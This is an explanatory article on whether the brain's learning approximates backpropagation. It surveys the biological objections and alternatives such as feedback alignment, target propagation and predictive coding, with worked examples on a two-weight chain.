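# Does the brain use a better learning algorithm than backpropagation?

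## Credit assignment, backpropagation and the objections from biology

Backpropagation is the method that trains nearly all modern artificial neural networks. When a network makes an error, backpropagation computes how much each connection contributed to it and how each connection should change. Brains also learn by changing connections, but nobody knows what determines which connections change. Some researchers think the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, approximates backpropagation. Others think it uses a different method that learns more from less experience. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped popularize backpropagation in the 1980s, has suggested that backpropagation may be better than the brain's algorithm.

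The answer matters for predicting how soon AI could match people. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *brains and backprop a key timeline crux*, sets out the reasoning. Suppose the brain outperforms deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) without using backpropagation, while drawing about as much power as a laptop and learning from far fewer examples than it has synapses. Then evolution found some other remarkable algorithm, a "secret sauce", and human-level AI probably has to wait for a conceptual advance. If the brain does use backpropagation, evolution and human engineers converged on the same solution, and the wait is probably shorter. But evolution may have had no route to backpropagation, in which case its absence from the brain would be poor evidence that the brain has something better.

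The premise that humans are superior dates from around 2018, and people now clearly win at fewer tasks. Commenters on the essay also questioned the inference. One expected AI to need several key insights, so that settling the question of backpropagation would still leave more than engineering to do. Another pointed out that backpropagation is only an efficient way to calculate a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the connections to reduce the error. If the brain follows a gradient obtained by other means, AI already has the main theoretical tool. That seems right, and it makes whether the brain does backpropagation a narrower question than the one forecasters care about.

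### Neurons, weights and credit

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other neurons and, when it has received enough, sends out brief electrical pulses called spikes. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes its signal to the next. Synapses differ in strength, and some excite the receiving cell while others inhibit it. Plasticity is a lasting change in a synapse's strength.

In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modeled neurons mathematically as logic devices that are either on or off (Quanta Magazine, *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, 2025). Most units in today's artificial networks have graded outputs instead. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, which correspond to synaptic strengths, then adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. One or more hidden layers of these units sit between the input and the output.

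Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each connection contributed to an error. *Learning Without Feedback* traces the term to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, a 2019 review by Whittington and Bogacz, gives the example of a child learning to name letters. A wrong pronunciation may come from faulty connections in speech areas, visual areas, the associative areas between them, or all three.

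The best-known theory of synaptic change does not solve this problem. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection strengthens when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards (2017) acknowledge in *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* that many experiments show plasticity depends on activity on both sides of the synapse. But an early synapse's effect on behaviour also depends on the synapses further along the pathway, and the activity of the two neurons it joins carries too little information about those.

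### Backpropagation on a chain of two weights

The smallest network that shows the difficulty has one input, one hidden unit and one output, with a weight on each connection. To keep the arithmetic plain, each unit simply passes on its weighted input. Let the input x be 1, the first weight w₁ be 0.5 and the second weight w₂ be 2. Then:

hidden activity: h = w₁ · x = 0.5

output: y = w₂ · h = 1

The target t is 2, so the output is too low. The loss, the quantity that learning should reduce, is half the squared error:

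L = ½ (y − t)² = ½ (1 − 2)² = 0.5

The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Learning moves each weight a little in the opposite direction. The chain rule of calculus gives both gradients as products of the effects along the path from the weight to the loss:

∂L/∂w₂ = (y − t) · h = −1 × 0.5 = −0.5

∂L/∂w₁ = (y − t) · w₂ · x = −1 × 2 × 1 = −2

Both derivatives are negative, so both weights should increase, w₁ by four times as much as w₂. If each weight increases by a tenth of the size of its derivative, w₁ becomes 0.7 and w₂ becomes 2.05. The output rises to 1.435 and the loss drops from 0.5 to about 0.16.

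The gradient for w₂ contains only the output error and the hidden unit's activity, both of which are present where that connection ends. The gradient for w₁ contains w₂, which belongs to a different connection, so it cannot be calculated from the error and the activities at the first connection alone. If w₂ is changed to −2, the input is still 1 and the hidden activity still 0.5. The output is −1, again too low, but the gradient for w₁ is (−3) × (−2) × 1 = 6, so w₁ should now shrink. Hebb's rule would make the same change to w₁ in both cases, and so would a version that added one broadcast message, "the output was too low".

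One can estimate the gradient by trial, without looking up w₂. Raising w₁ by 0.01 lowers the loss by 0.0198, which gives a slope of −1.98. But this method needs an extra run of the network for every weight, and the human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses. Backpropagation gets all the gradients with an amount of computation comparable to one forward pass, as *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) explains, because it computes one error term per neuron and reuses it for every weight that leads into that neuron.

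In a full network the error term δ of an output neuron is the target minus the output. For a hidden neuron j it is a sum over all the neurons k to which j sends its signal, scaled by the slope f′ of the neuron's own activation function at its summed input aⱼ:

δⱼ = f′(aⱼ) · Σₖ wₖⱼ δₖ

Backpropagation changes the weight from neuron i to neuron j in proportion to δⱼ · xᵢ, the receiving neuron's error term times the sending neuron's activity. It computes the error terms one layer at a time, from the output back toward the input, using the same weights that carried the activity forward.

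### The objections

Grossberg (1987), in *Competitive Learning*, compared backpropagation with several other network models, including his own adaptive resonance theory. Later authors credit that paper with the objection now known as weight transport. Crick (1989), in the *Nature* article *The recent excitement about neural networks*, judged most such networks unrealistic in important respects and thought it "unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation" (quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn*). O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, traces to Crick's article a widespread belief that backpropagation is incompatible with the biology of the brain. O'Reilly rejects that belief and has his own theory of how cortex approximates the algorithm.

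The list of objections has grown since, and some apply more broadly than others. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) lists the need for exact gradients first. That objection applies to exact backpropagation but not to a brain that follows a gradient approximately.

Backpropagation requires **weight transport**, meaning that the backward path has to use the forward weights, as the first gradient in the chain had to use w₂. Guerguiev and colleagues point out that early visual areas would therefore need precise information about billions of synapses in later areas, and no known mechanism could deliver it. Two-way wiring alone would not help much. Pairs of cortical neurons connect in both directions more often than chance predicts, but not always, and Whittington and Bogacz add that the two strengths would still have to match. The objection is about as strong as it ever was against the exact algorithm,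 but it has weakened against approximations, because networks can learn some tasks well even when errors come back through fixed random weights, a method known as feedback alignment.

Every approximation of backpropagation still needs feedback that differs from neuron to neuron. Early theories instead had a neuromodulator, a chemical that spreads widely through brain tissue, carry one global error signal to all synapses. Whittington and Bogacz report that learning in such models is slow and does not scale with network size.

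**Signed errors.** Each error term also has a sign, which determines whether a synapse strengthens or weakens. Spikes have no sign, but a neuron could signal errors by firing above or below a baseline rate. Guerguiev and colleagues argue that this becomes unreliable as learning succeeds, because random variation in the spiking flips the sign more often as the error shrinks toward zero. Groups of error neurons could average out the noise, but this would require many extra cells for every hidden neuron. The same problem affects any approximation that sends errors as separate signals. *Biologically Plausible Learning via Bidirectional Spike-Based Distillation* (2025) still raises it as an objection to two more recent proposals. O'Reilly's theory avoids the problem by having no error neurons. The error is instead the difference between a neuron's activity at one moment and its activity shortly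 afterwards, which can be negative even though firing rates cannot.

Backpropagation has separate phases: it runs forward, stops, and then runs backward. No early weight can change until the errors from all later layers have arrived, a constraint called update locking. The backward signals also change weights without changing the network's activity, which *The neural coding framework for learning generative models* lists as a further mismatch with the brain, where circuits run continuously. Several approximations to backpropagation have similar problems. One older model weakens synapses between co-active neurons while the network predicts and strengthens them once the correct answer is present, so it needs a signal that marks the current phase. Whittington and Bogacz doubt that anyone has established such a signal in the brain, though they mention brain rhythms as a candidate. A smoother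 successor still needs something to switch plasticity off when no target is present.

In backpropagation, a weight's change depends on what the sending neuron was doing during the forward pass, so that activity must remain available until the error arrives. For a single image the gap is short. For a sequence, the standard method (backpropagation through time) stores the network's state at every step and then sends errors backward through the whole record. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) includes both stored activations and this unrolling over time in its list of constraints. A brain presumably keeps no such complete record, which is an objection to the exact algorithm. But any rule that assigns credit for something a neuron did seconds ago needs some trace of it, and some approximations keep a fading trace at each synapse.

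Another old objection is that the formula for δ contains the slope of a smooth activation function, and a spike has no useful slope. Whittington and Bogacz consider this largely solved, because versions of backpropagation now exist for networks of spiking neurons. They argue that the newer models overturn a thirty-year dogma that the algorithm is too complicated for the brain. This is a claim about what a brain could do, and the models cannot establish whether it does any of this without empirical evidence.

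### The pyramidal neuron and feedback in the cortex

Many of the proposals rely on the anatomy of the pyramidal neuron, the most common neuron in the cortex. It has a cone-shaped cell body and two sets of dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its input. The basal dendrites spread out near the base of the cell. The apical dendrite rises from the tip of the cone toward the surface of the cortex and branches there.

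Cortical areas form a rough hierarchy. In vision, signals from the eyes reach the primary visual cortex and pass from there to areas that respond to more complex features. Feedback connections run the other way, from higher areas to lower ones. According to Guerguiev and colleagues, sensory input to the primary sensory areas arrives largely at the basal dendrites, while feedback arrives largely at the far branches of the apical dendrite. Those branches are electrically remote from the cell body, but strong input there can set off a plateau potential, a prolonged rise in voltage that makes the cell fire a burst of spikes. Experiments in living animals indicate that plateau potentials can guide plasticity.

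A cell built like this could receive information about errors without mixing it with the sensory signal. That removes one obstacle but gives little evidence of what the feedback carries. Attention also works through feedback. When a monkey fixes its gaze on an object, the cortical neurons that represent the object become more active. Pieter Roelfsema, who found this with his colleagues, told Quanta Magazine that this feedback is not an error signal. O'Reilly doubts that tissue as densely interconnected as the cortex keeps any two channels strictly separate.

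### Learning rule, objective, architecture and data

Some objections to backpropagation are really about the objective, the architecture or the data rather than the learning rule. A learning rule is the procedure that turns activity and feedback into changes in connection strength. The objective is the quantity those changes should improve, such as the loss in the chain above. The architecture is the arrangement of neurons and connections, and the data are the experiences from which the system learns. Backpropagation computes gradients for the learning rule and works with a very wide range of objectives, architectures and data.

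One objection is that the brain has no teacher to supply correct answers. According to *brains and backprop a key timeline crux*, Hinton replies that a network can get an error without one, by trying to reconstruct its own input or by using the context around a word to learn what the word means. Both methods change the objective but keep the learning rule, so the objection applies to training on labelled examples rather than to backpropagation.

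The same separation matters when people and machines perform differently. A commenter on the essay cited the argument that children hear too few words to infer a language from scratch, so much of grammar must be inborn. If so, a child and a machine could share a learning rule and still need very different amounts of language. The commenter also cited capsule networks, which Hinton designed to represent objects in three dimensions, as he believes people do. Ordinary image-recognition networks don't represent objects this way. Backpropagation trains both kinds of network, which differ in architecture. When a brain learns better than a machine, that is evidence of a better learning rule only to the extent that the other three are equal, and they are never equal when we compare whole people with whole AI systems.

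### Four senses of "superior"

"Better" can refer to final performance, meaning how well a system does once it has had all the data and computing time it can use. Backpropagation has the strongest record of any known method by this measure. O'Reilly calls it the only learning mechanism with proven power at this scale, and *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* finds no alternative that matches its combination of scalability, generality and fit with existing hardware. These comparisons exclude the brain's own learning rule because nobody knows what it is.

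A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs less experience to reach a given level of performance. Most people who suspect that the brain has a superior algorithm have this kind of superiority in mind. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, told Quanta Magazine that brains generalise and learn "better and faster" than the AI systems of the time. But brains and AI systems also differ in architecture and data, and those differences make it harder to compare their algorithms on sample efficiency than on other measures.

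Continual learning is learning from a stream of new experience without losing what came before. Grossberg's main objection to backpropagation in *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence* (2020) is that networks trained with it can suffer catastrophic forgetting, in which new training wipes out part of what they knew. He lists 17 differences, first published in 1988, between backpropagation and his own adaptive resonance theory, which he claims overcomes every problem on the list. He also cites Hinton, who in a 2017 interview advised the field to "throw it all away and start over". Grossberg writes that forgetting can affect any algorithm that adjusts shared weights by the gradient of the current batch of data while ignoring earlier batches. This suggests that the backward pass is not the cause, since a brain that obtained the same gradient by biological means and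 used it in the same way would forget just as badly.

The remaining sense of "better" concerns energy and hardware. The brain uses only about as much power as a laptop, but that reflects the physics of neurons as well as their learning rule. A digital computer can transport weights by copying them from one place to another, but *Learning Without Feedback* notes that the need for matching weights severely constrains how a chip accesses its memory. On a chip that keeps memory and computation side by side, as a brain does, a rule that used only local information could be the better choice even if it were somewhat less accurate.

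## Models that send errors back through separate feedback connections

In the two-weight chain, the gradient for the first weight contained w₂, which is stored at a different synapse. Several models avoid this problem by sending errors back through separate synapses, whose weights do not have to match the forward ones. These feedback weights are fixed in some models and learned in others.

### Feedback alignment

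Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, put fixed random numbers on the return path. The error term of a hidden neuron j becomes

δⱼ = f′(aⱼ) · Σₖ bⱼₖ δₖ

This is the backpropagation formula with a random feedback weight bⱼₖ in place of the forward weight wₖⱼ. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

Backpropagation sends the hidden layer the signal Wᵀe, where e is the list of output errors, W is the matrix of output weights and Wᵀ is its transpose (the same weights read in the backward direction). Feedback alignment instead sends Be, where B is a fixed matrix of random feedback weights. The hidden layer's changes reduce the loss as long as the two signals point within 90° of each other, which means that eᵀWBe is positive. In simulations by Lillicrap and colleagues, the angle began near 90°, where feedback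 is useless because it pushes a hidden neuron the wrong way about as often as the right way. The angle then shrank, though it never reached zero. Since B was fixed, Wᵀ must have moved toward B during learning.

B influences W indirectly, in two steps. Every change to the hidden weights contains Be, so the hidden weights gradually take on some of B's structure. The hidden neurons' activity depends on those weights, and every change to W is the output error multiplied by that activity. To show this sequence, the researchers trained only the hidden weights for a while, then only W, then only the hidden weights again. Training the hidden weights worked well only after W had been trained.

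### The chain with feedback of the wrong sign

The chain from the previous section started with x = 1, w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 2 and a target t of 2. Suppose the error now comes back through a feedback weight b of −0.3, which has the opposite sign to w₂. With a very small learning rate η the changes are:

Δw₁ = η · b · (t − y) · x = −0.3 · η · (t − y)

Δw₂ = η · (t − y) · h = w₁ · η · (t − y)

The output starts at 1 and should rise, but it falls because w₁ shrinks. Although w₂ grows, as it should, it grows too slowly to compensate.

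| Point on the path | w₁ | w₂ | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| w₁ crosses zero | 0 | 2.42 | 0 | 2 |
| Lowest output | −0.70 | 1.61 | −1.12 | 4.87 |
| w₂ crosses zero | −1.20 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| End | −1.5 | −1.33 | 2 | 0 |

The loss grows almost tenfold before learning succeeds. Once w₁ is negative, the hidden activity is negative too, so raising the output requires lowering w₂, and the rule for w₂ does this. w₁ still moves in the direction that increases the error, but from w₁ = −0.70 onward the changes in w₂ more than make up for this. Once w₂ drops below zero, it has the same sign as b, so the feedback is correct and the changes to both weights reduce the error.

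*Learning in the Machine* (2016) solves this system exactly. Dividing one update by the other gives a curve that the weights have to follow:

w₂ = w₁² / (2b) + C

The constant C depends only on the starting weights and is 2.42 here. A square is never negative, so as w₁ moves away from zero, the first term makes w₂ more positive if b is positive and more negative if b is negative. *Learning in the Machine* also proves that linear chains of any length reach the lowest possible error if no feedback weight is zero and the learning rate is very small.

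Learning can also succeed without alignment. If the same chain starts at w₁ = 1.2 and w₂ = 1.5, the output rises straight to 2 while w₂ stays positive, because the changes in w₂ reduce the error faster than the misdirected changes in w₁ increase it. *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the work, describes a small region of such starting points and recommends avoiding it by starting with weights near zero. C is then also close to zero, and w₂ takes the sign of b almost immediately.

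Random feedback does more damage in a chain of single neurons than in a wide layer, because a single feedback weight has either the right sign or the wrong one. In a wide layer, the random feedback signal starts roughly at right angles to the correct signal and does little harm while the forward weights adapt.

Feedback alignment removes weight transport and does not need precise two-way wiring. Lillicrap and colleagues deleted half the connections in each direction, so only a quarter of the forward connections and their feedback partners were both still in place. The network still learned to recognize handwritten digits as well as backpropagation. They also built a version with neurons that fire at random and forward and backward signals that run continuously, so the method does not strictly need separate phases.

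The method still needs signed errors that differ from neuron to neuron. The simulated feedback also changes synapses without changing the neurons' activity, whereas the researchers think feedback in real circuits probably changes both.

Alignment also weakens in large networks. In *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (2019), Akrout, Wilson and colleagues trained networks of 18 and 50 layers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In most layers, the feedback signal stayed more than 80° away from the one backpropagation would have sent. The forward weights had barely aligned, and the networks learned almost nothing. *Align, then memorise* (2020) describes the method as notorious for failing on convolutional networks, which apply the same set of weights at every position in an image. A variant called sign-symmetry gives each feedback weight the sign of its forward partner,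 which would rule out −0.3 in the chain. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) reports that sign-symmetry comes close to backpropagation on ImageNet, although Akrout's group found a larger gap. The brain would still need a mechanism to keep billions of signs matched, though this is easier than matching strengths.

### Sending the error directly to every layer

In feedback alignment, the error travels back one layer at a time. Nøkland (*Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, 2016) sent it straight from the output to each hidden layer through that layer's own random matrix. For the first of two hidden layers, feedback alignment computes B₁δ₂, where δ₂ is the error signal of the second, while direct feedback alignment computes B₁e, where e is the output error. Both methods then multiply the result by the slope of the neuron's activation function. The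 two methods are identical in a network with one hidden layer, such as the chain.

In one experiment, Nøkland froze the first hidden layer of a digit-recognition network at random weights and trained the upper layers with backpropagation until the training error was about 5%. He then unfroze the first layer and trained it with direct feedback. The error rose at first and then fell to zero over about 50 passes through the data, as one would expect if the upper layers had to adapt to the new feedback.

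His theoretical argument relies on the feedback keeping a steady direction. When the correct answers are coded as 0 or 1, an output between them is always too low or always too high for a given image, so the sign of its error never changes. The feedback to each hidden neuron is therefore fairly consistent, which gives the forward weights a stable direction to align with. The theorem does not guarantee that training converges.

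Direct feedback weakens the objection about update locking. Each layer must still wait for the output, but not for errors to pass back through the layers in between. A lower area also needs no return connections from the area just above it. But the output has to reach every earlier layer, and each neuron still needs its own signed error. Nøkland also found that a network could learn when the error was delivered only to the first hidden layer and the forward connections carried it onward.

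### Feedback weights that learn to match

The return connections can learn too. Baldi, Sadowski and Lu (2017), in a later paper also called *Learning in the Machine*, trained them in simulation with the same algorithm as the forward connections. The best-developed version dates from 1994, when Kolen and Pollack observed that two synapses with different strengths will become equal if both receive the same changes and decay by the same small fraction λ at every step. The equal changes don't affect the gap between the two strengths, while the decay multiplies it by 1 − λ at each step. In the chain, w₂ = 2 and b = −0.3 differ by 2.3. With λ = 0.01, the gap falls to 0.84 after 100 steps and to about 0.015 after 500, whatever the network is learning.

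With the decay, the two sets of weights can start at any values. According to *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates*, Zipser and Rumelhart had earlier proposed making identical changes to synapses that also start out identical, which brings back the implausible symmetry.

Akrout and colleagues point out that sending a synapse's changes in strength to another synapse is no more feasible in a brain than sending the strength itself. They designed a circuit that does neither. A forward synapse changes according to the product of the activity arriving at it and the error signal sent to its neuron. The corresponding return synapse takes that error signal as its input and the forward activity as its teaching signal. Both synapses multiply the same two numbers, so their changes match.

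The circuit answers the literal weight-transport objection because it doesn't copy weights between the two paths, but both paths must have the same learning rate and decay. If separate cells carry the errors, each forward cell also needs a partner in the return path. Akrout and colleagues cite the cerebellum as evidence that development can produce such precise wiring. In at least some mammals, each Purkinje cell, a large output neuron, connects with exactly one suitable incoming climbing fibre. *Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry* (2020) calls the requirement for exactly matching changes "as biologically suspect as exact weight symmetry", though the rule still worked in its simulations when the changes were somewhat noisy. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (2026) raises a similar doubt, since real neurons are noisy and vary in shape. The amount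 of mismatch the rule can tolerate probably matters more than whether it needs perfect symmetry in theory, and the simulations only partly establish that amount.

A **weight mirror** learns the matching weights from noise. The network pauses processing its input, and the neurons of one layer fire at random. Their activity passes through the forward weights to the next layer, the feedback cells copy the activity of both layers, and each feedback synapse changes by Hebb's rule. In the chain, a hidden activity of +1 gives an output of +2, and −1 gives −2, so the product of the two activities is 2 in both cases. On average, this product is w₂ times the variance of the noise, so b drifts toward a positive multiple of w₂ from any starting value, while a decay term keeps it from growing without limit.

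Mirroring kept the feedback weights of a 50-layer network within 12° of the forward weights, and both the mirror and the Kolen-Pollack circuit came within about a percentage point of backpropagation on ImageNet. The mirror does not need matched learning rates, but it again requires separate phases, one for learning the task and one for copying weights. Akrout's group suggests that the copying might happen during sleep, in short pauses or even before birth, since it needs no sensory input. The layers also have to take turns producing noise, although every second layer can do so at the same time. More recent methods, phaseless alignment learning and a version of it for spiking neurons, also use noise to estimate the effect of distant weights, according to *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*.

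Neither mechanism explains where the errors come from or how neurons represent their sign.

### Target propagation

Target propagation sends each layer a target, the activity it should have had, instead of an error. The layer then changes its incoming weights to bring its actual activity closer to the target. The feedback connections compute the targets, so they have to learn an approximate inverse of the forward connections. They learn it during ordinary activity by reconstructing each layer's activity from the layer above.

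In the chain, the hidden activity is 0.5, the output is 1 and the desired output is 2. The forward step doubles the hidden activity, so a perfect inverse halves the desired output and returns a hidden target of 1, and w₁ should change until the hidden activity is 1. If the return connection has learned to multiply by 0.6 instead of 0.5, it returns a hidden target of 1.2. When the hidden activity reaches 1, the output is correct, but the hidden target is still 1.2, so w₁ keeps growing and pushes the output above 2.

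Difference target propagation, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2015, corrects for this. If g is the learned inverse, the hidden layer's target becomes:

target for h = h + g(t) − g(y)

At the start this gives 0.5 + 1.2 − 0.6 = 1.1. When the output equals its target, the last two terms cancel, so the hidden target equals the current activity and learning stops. An imperfect inverse can still make the steps too large or too small, but it no longer disturbs a correct solution.

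Target propagation avoids weight transport because its feedback weights learn by reconstruction. It also weakens the objection about signed errors, because layers send each other activity levels. Nøkland notes that the error appears as a change in the activity of the same neurons that do the forward processing. Each neuron still has to compare its activity with its target, but it can do so internally.

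Target propagation still needs separate phases. *Biologically Plausible Learning via Bidirectional Spike-Based Distillation* objects that each layer has to send two kinds of signal at different times and that training is often unstable. It says the difference correction improves stability but adds little biological plausibility. That seems fair, because the correction needs the return path to process both the actual output and the desired one. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, feedback alignment offers similar biological advantages more simply, because it has no inverses to learn. The two methods may be more similar than they appear, since Lillicrap and colleagues found signs that feedback alignment pushes the forward weights toward a pseudoinverse of the feedback matrix, which is the closest thing to an inverse when a matrix has none.

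### Whether errors arrive in time

Most simulations of these rules assume that an error signal arrives while the activity that caused it is still present, regardless of the delay. In *Does Feedback Alignment Work at Biological Timescales?*, Bacvanski, Ziyin and Poggio (2025) dropped that assumption. In their model, activity and weights change continuously and together, without separate phases for processing and learning. Neurons respond to input with the shortest time constant, plasticity has a much longer one, and weight decay has the longest. Activity and error change a forward synapse only while both are present. The feedback weights are also learned, so the model is closer to Kolen-Pollack learning than to the original feedback alignment.

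Suppose an image stays on for a time T and its error signal lasts equally long but arrives with a delay Δ. When plasticity is much slower than the presentation, the useful part of the weight change is proportional to the overlap:

useful change ∝ T − |Δ|, or zero if the delay is longer than T

If each image is shown for 50 milliseconds and its error arrives 20 milliseconds late, the image and its error overlap for 30 milliseconds. For the other 20, the synapse pairs the current image with the error from a different one. This is like training with the wrong label 40% of the time. When the researchers gave ordinary networks a corresponding share of wrong labels, accuracy declined similarly.

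The simulations agreed with the formula. In networks that sent the error directly to each layer, learning on handwritten digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels was fairly robust to short delays. Accuracy was around 70% at intermediate delays, where the overlap was partial, and fell to about 10%, which is chance for ten digits, when the delay reached the length of the presentation. In a task that involved separating two rings of points, the error travelled back layer by layer, and deeper networks tolerated less delay and needed longer presentations. The lag added up at every step, so timing favours direct feedback.

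With 50-millisecond presentations, learning became robust only when the plasticity time constant exceeded about 2 seconds, or about 40 times the length of a presentation. Bacvanski and colleagues treat this threshold as a testable prediction, and it falls within the range of about 0.3 to 10 seconds that they take from experiments. But in their equations a longer time constant also makes the weights change more slowly, so learning may have failed at shorter time constants partly because its steps were too large.

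The model also treats early and late errors almost alike. In real synapses, activity leaves a short-lived trace, called an eligibility trace, and only an error that arrives afterwards can turn it into a lasting change. The researchers left this out but expect the overlap principle to hold, presumably as overlap between the error and the trace. A trace that lasted for seconds would allow far longer delays than a 50-millisecond image does, but one image's contribution would have to be kept separate from those of later images.

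They conclude that timing is a more fundamental constraint than weight transport. Their evidence comes from non-spiking networks with at most three hidden layers, tested on shrunken digits, more than 89% of which a simple linear classifier already gets right. They expect the method to be hard to scale to deeper networks, but say it is unclear how many layers the brain effectively has.

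## Models in which network activity settles before synapses change

In feedback alignment and related models, error signals sent back through the network change synapses but not the neurons' activity. In another family of models, feedback changes the activity first. The input is fixed at one end of the network and the correct answer at the other, and the neurons in between adjust to each other until their activity settles. Each synapse then changes according to the activity at its own two ends. These models also need a way for neurons to represent errors, and they differ on whether this requires special neurons in the cortex.

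### Predictive coding

Predictive coding began in the 1950s as a method for compressing signals. If the receiver can predict most of a signal, the sender only has to transmit the part that the prediction missed. Casnici, Frenkel and Dauwels (2025), in *Bio-Inspired Artificial Neural Networks based on Predictive Coding*, trace the idea to a 1999 model of the visual cortex by Rao and Ballard. In that model, each area predicts the activity of the area below it, and only the unpredicted part is sent upward. *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) says this accounts for end-stopping, in which a visual neuron responds to a short bar but less to a longer one. The longer bar is easier to predict from its surroundings, so it leaves less prediction error.

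The network has two kinds of neurons. Value neurons hold the current estimate of the outside world, and error neurons compute the difference between a value and its prediction.

Rao and Ballard's model learned from images alone, whereas the network in Whittington and Bogacz's *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network* (2017) was also given correct answers to learn from. Its predictions run from the input toward the output. In a child learning the sound of a letter, they would run from associative areas down to the auditory cortex, where the parent's voice supplies the correct answer.

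Settling reduces a quantity called the energy, which is half the sum of the squared prediction errors. For the chain of two weights it is:

E = ½ (h − w₁x)² + ½ (y − w₂h)²

The first bracket is the hidden unit's error e₁, and the second is the output error e₂. Both activity and weights move in the direction that lowers E:

change in h ∝ −e₁ + w₂e₂

Δw₁ ∝ e₁ · x

Δw₂ ∝ e₂ · h

Activity changes much faster than the weights, so it settles first. As before, x is 1, w₁ is 0.5 and w₂ is 2. When the network is only predicting, its output is not held fixed, and both errors shrink to zero. The chain settles at h = 0.5 and y = 1, as in an ordinary forward pass.

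To teach the network, hold y at 2. The output error jumps to 1 and pushes the hidden unit up. As h rises, the output error shrinks, but h also moves away from the 0.5 that the input predicts, so the hidden error grows and pulls it back. The two forces balance when

−(h − 0.5) + 2 (2 − 2h) = 0

which gives h = 0.9. The hidden error is now 0.4 and the output error 0.2, and the energy has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1.

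The weights change only after the activity has settled. The increases are proportional to 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for w₁ and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for w₂, compared with 2 and 0.5 under backpropagation. A higher learning rate could make up for the smaller increases, but the ratio between them also differs, at about 2.2 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

The change in w₁ depends only on quantities at its own two ends, because settling has already carried the influence of w₂ to the hidden unit. The weight transport problem partly remains, because the output error reaches the hidden unit multiplied by w₂, so the return synapse has to match the forward one. The learning rule changes both by the same amount, so they stay matched only if they start that way. Preliminary simulations by Whittington and Bogacz suggested that the network can learn well even without a match. The model also pairs every value neuron with its own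 error neuron, and Whittington and Bogacz know of no evidence for such pairing in the cortex.

### When the update matches backpropagation

In the settled chain, the hidden error is w₂ times the output error (0.4 = 2 × 0.2), which is the same formula backpropagation uses for its error terms. The weight changes differ from backpropagation's only because the activities have moved, so any version that matches backpropagation must keep this movement small or stop it from affecting the weights.

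| Version of the rule | Hidden activity | Change in w₁ | Change in w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Predictive coding | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| With output variance 100 (changes multiplied by 100) | 0.519 | 1.92 | 0.499 |
| With fixed predictions | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

Whittington and Bogacz identified three cases in which the rules agree or nearly agree. In one, the network already predicts the correct answer, and neither rule changes the weights. In another, the prediction is close, and the two rules change the weights in nearly the same direction. With a target of 1.1 instead of 2, for example, w₁ changes 3.7 times as much as w₂.

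In the remaining case, the network matches the gradient closely whatever its accuracy. The full model divides each error by a variance, which represents how noisy that layer is. A large variance at the output shrinks the output error, so the hidden unit's activity hardly changes. In a test on handwritten digits, networks with an output variance of 1 and of 100 both misclassified 1.7% to 1.8% of new images, about the same as networks trained with backpropagation. A close match to the gradient therefore made little difference on this fairly easy task. The match also becomes exact only as the error neurons' activity approaches zero, and Whittington and Bogacz doubt that spiking neurons could represent such small errors reliably.

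Millidge and colleagues extended the equivalence from simple layered networks to any calculation built from differentiable steps, including convolutional and recurrent networks. The review *Predictive Coding* (2021) and Rosenbaum's *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation* (2022) both explain that the equivalence relies on the fixed prediction assumption. Under this assumption, the network stores the predictions from its forward pass and keeps using them while activity settles.

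In the chain, the output error then stays at 1 however far the hidden unit moves. The hidden unit settles at 2.5, where its error is 2, and the weight changes exactly match those of backpropagation. But the rule for w₂ still uses the old activity of 0.5, so a real neuron would have to fire at its new rate while its outgoing synapse changed according to the old one. Rosenbaum shows that without this assumption, the settled errors are generally not the true gradients. Ordinary predictive coding still trained his five-layer network on digits about as well as backpropagation, but it failed to converge on a larger network.

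Song, Lukasiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Can the Brain Do Backpropagation?*, obtained exact agreement through timing instead. Their method has three conditions:

- The network must settle on its own prediction before the correct answer appears.
- Activity must then move in full steps, with a step size of 1.
- Each layer of weights must change at one particular step, starting with the layer nearest the output.

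In the chain, w₂ changes at step 0, when the output error is 1 and the hidden activity is still 0.5, so it changes by 0.5. The hidden activity then rises by 2 × 1 to 2.5, and w₁ changes at step 1, when the hidden error is 2. In a deeper network, each layer's weights change just as the error reaches that layer, before the error has changed the activity feeding into those weights. Song and colleagues also found that the timing could be set locally, with a synapse changing when its error neuron becomes active after several silent steps.

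This result is impressive, but the exact method is harder to reconcile with biology. According to the meta-review from NeurIPS (2020), the conference that accepted the paper, all reviewers considered it less plausible than ordinary predictive coding. The input has to come first and the answer only after the network has settled, and the learning rule is more complicated. Rosenbaum found that predictive coding with fixed predictions and a step size of 1 is backpropagation with extra steps, and he questions whether it is any more plausible than backpropagation.

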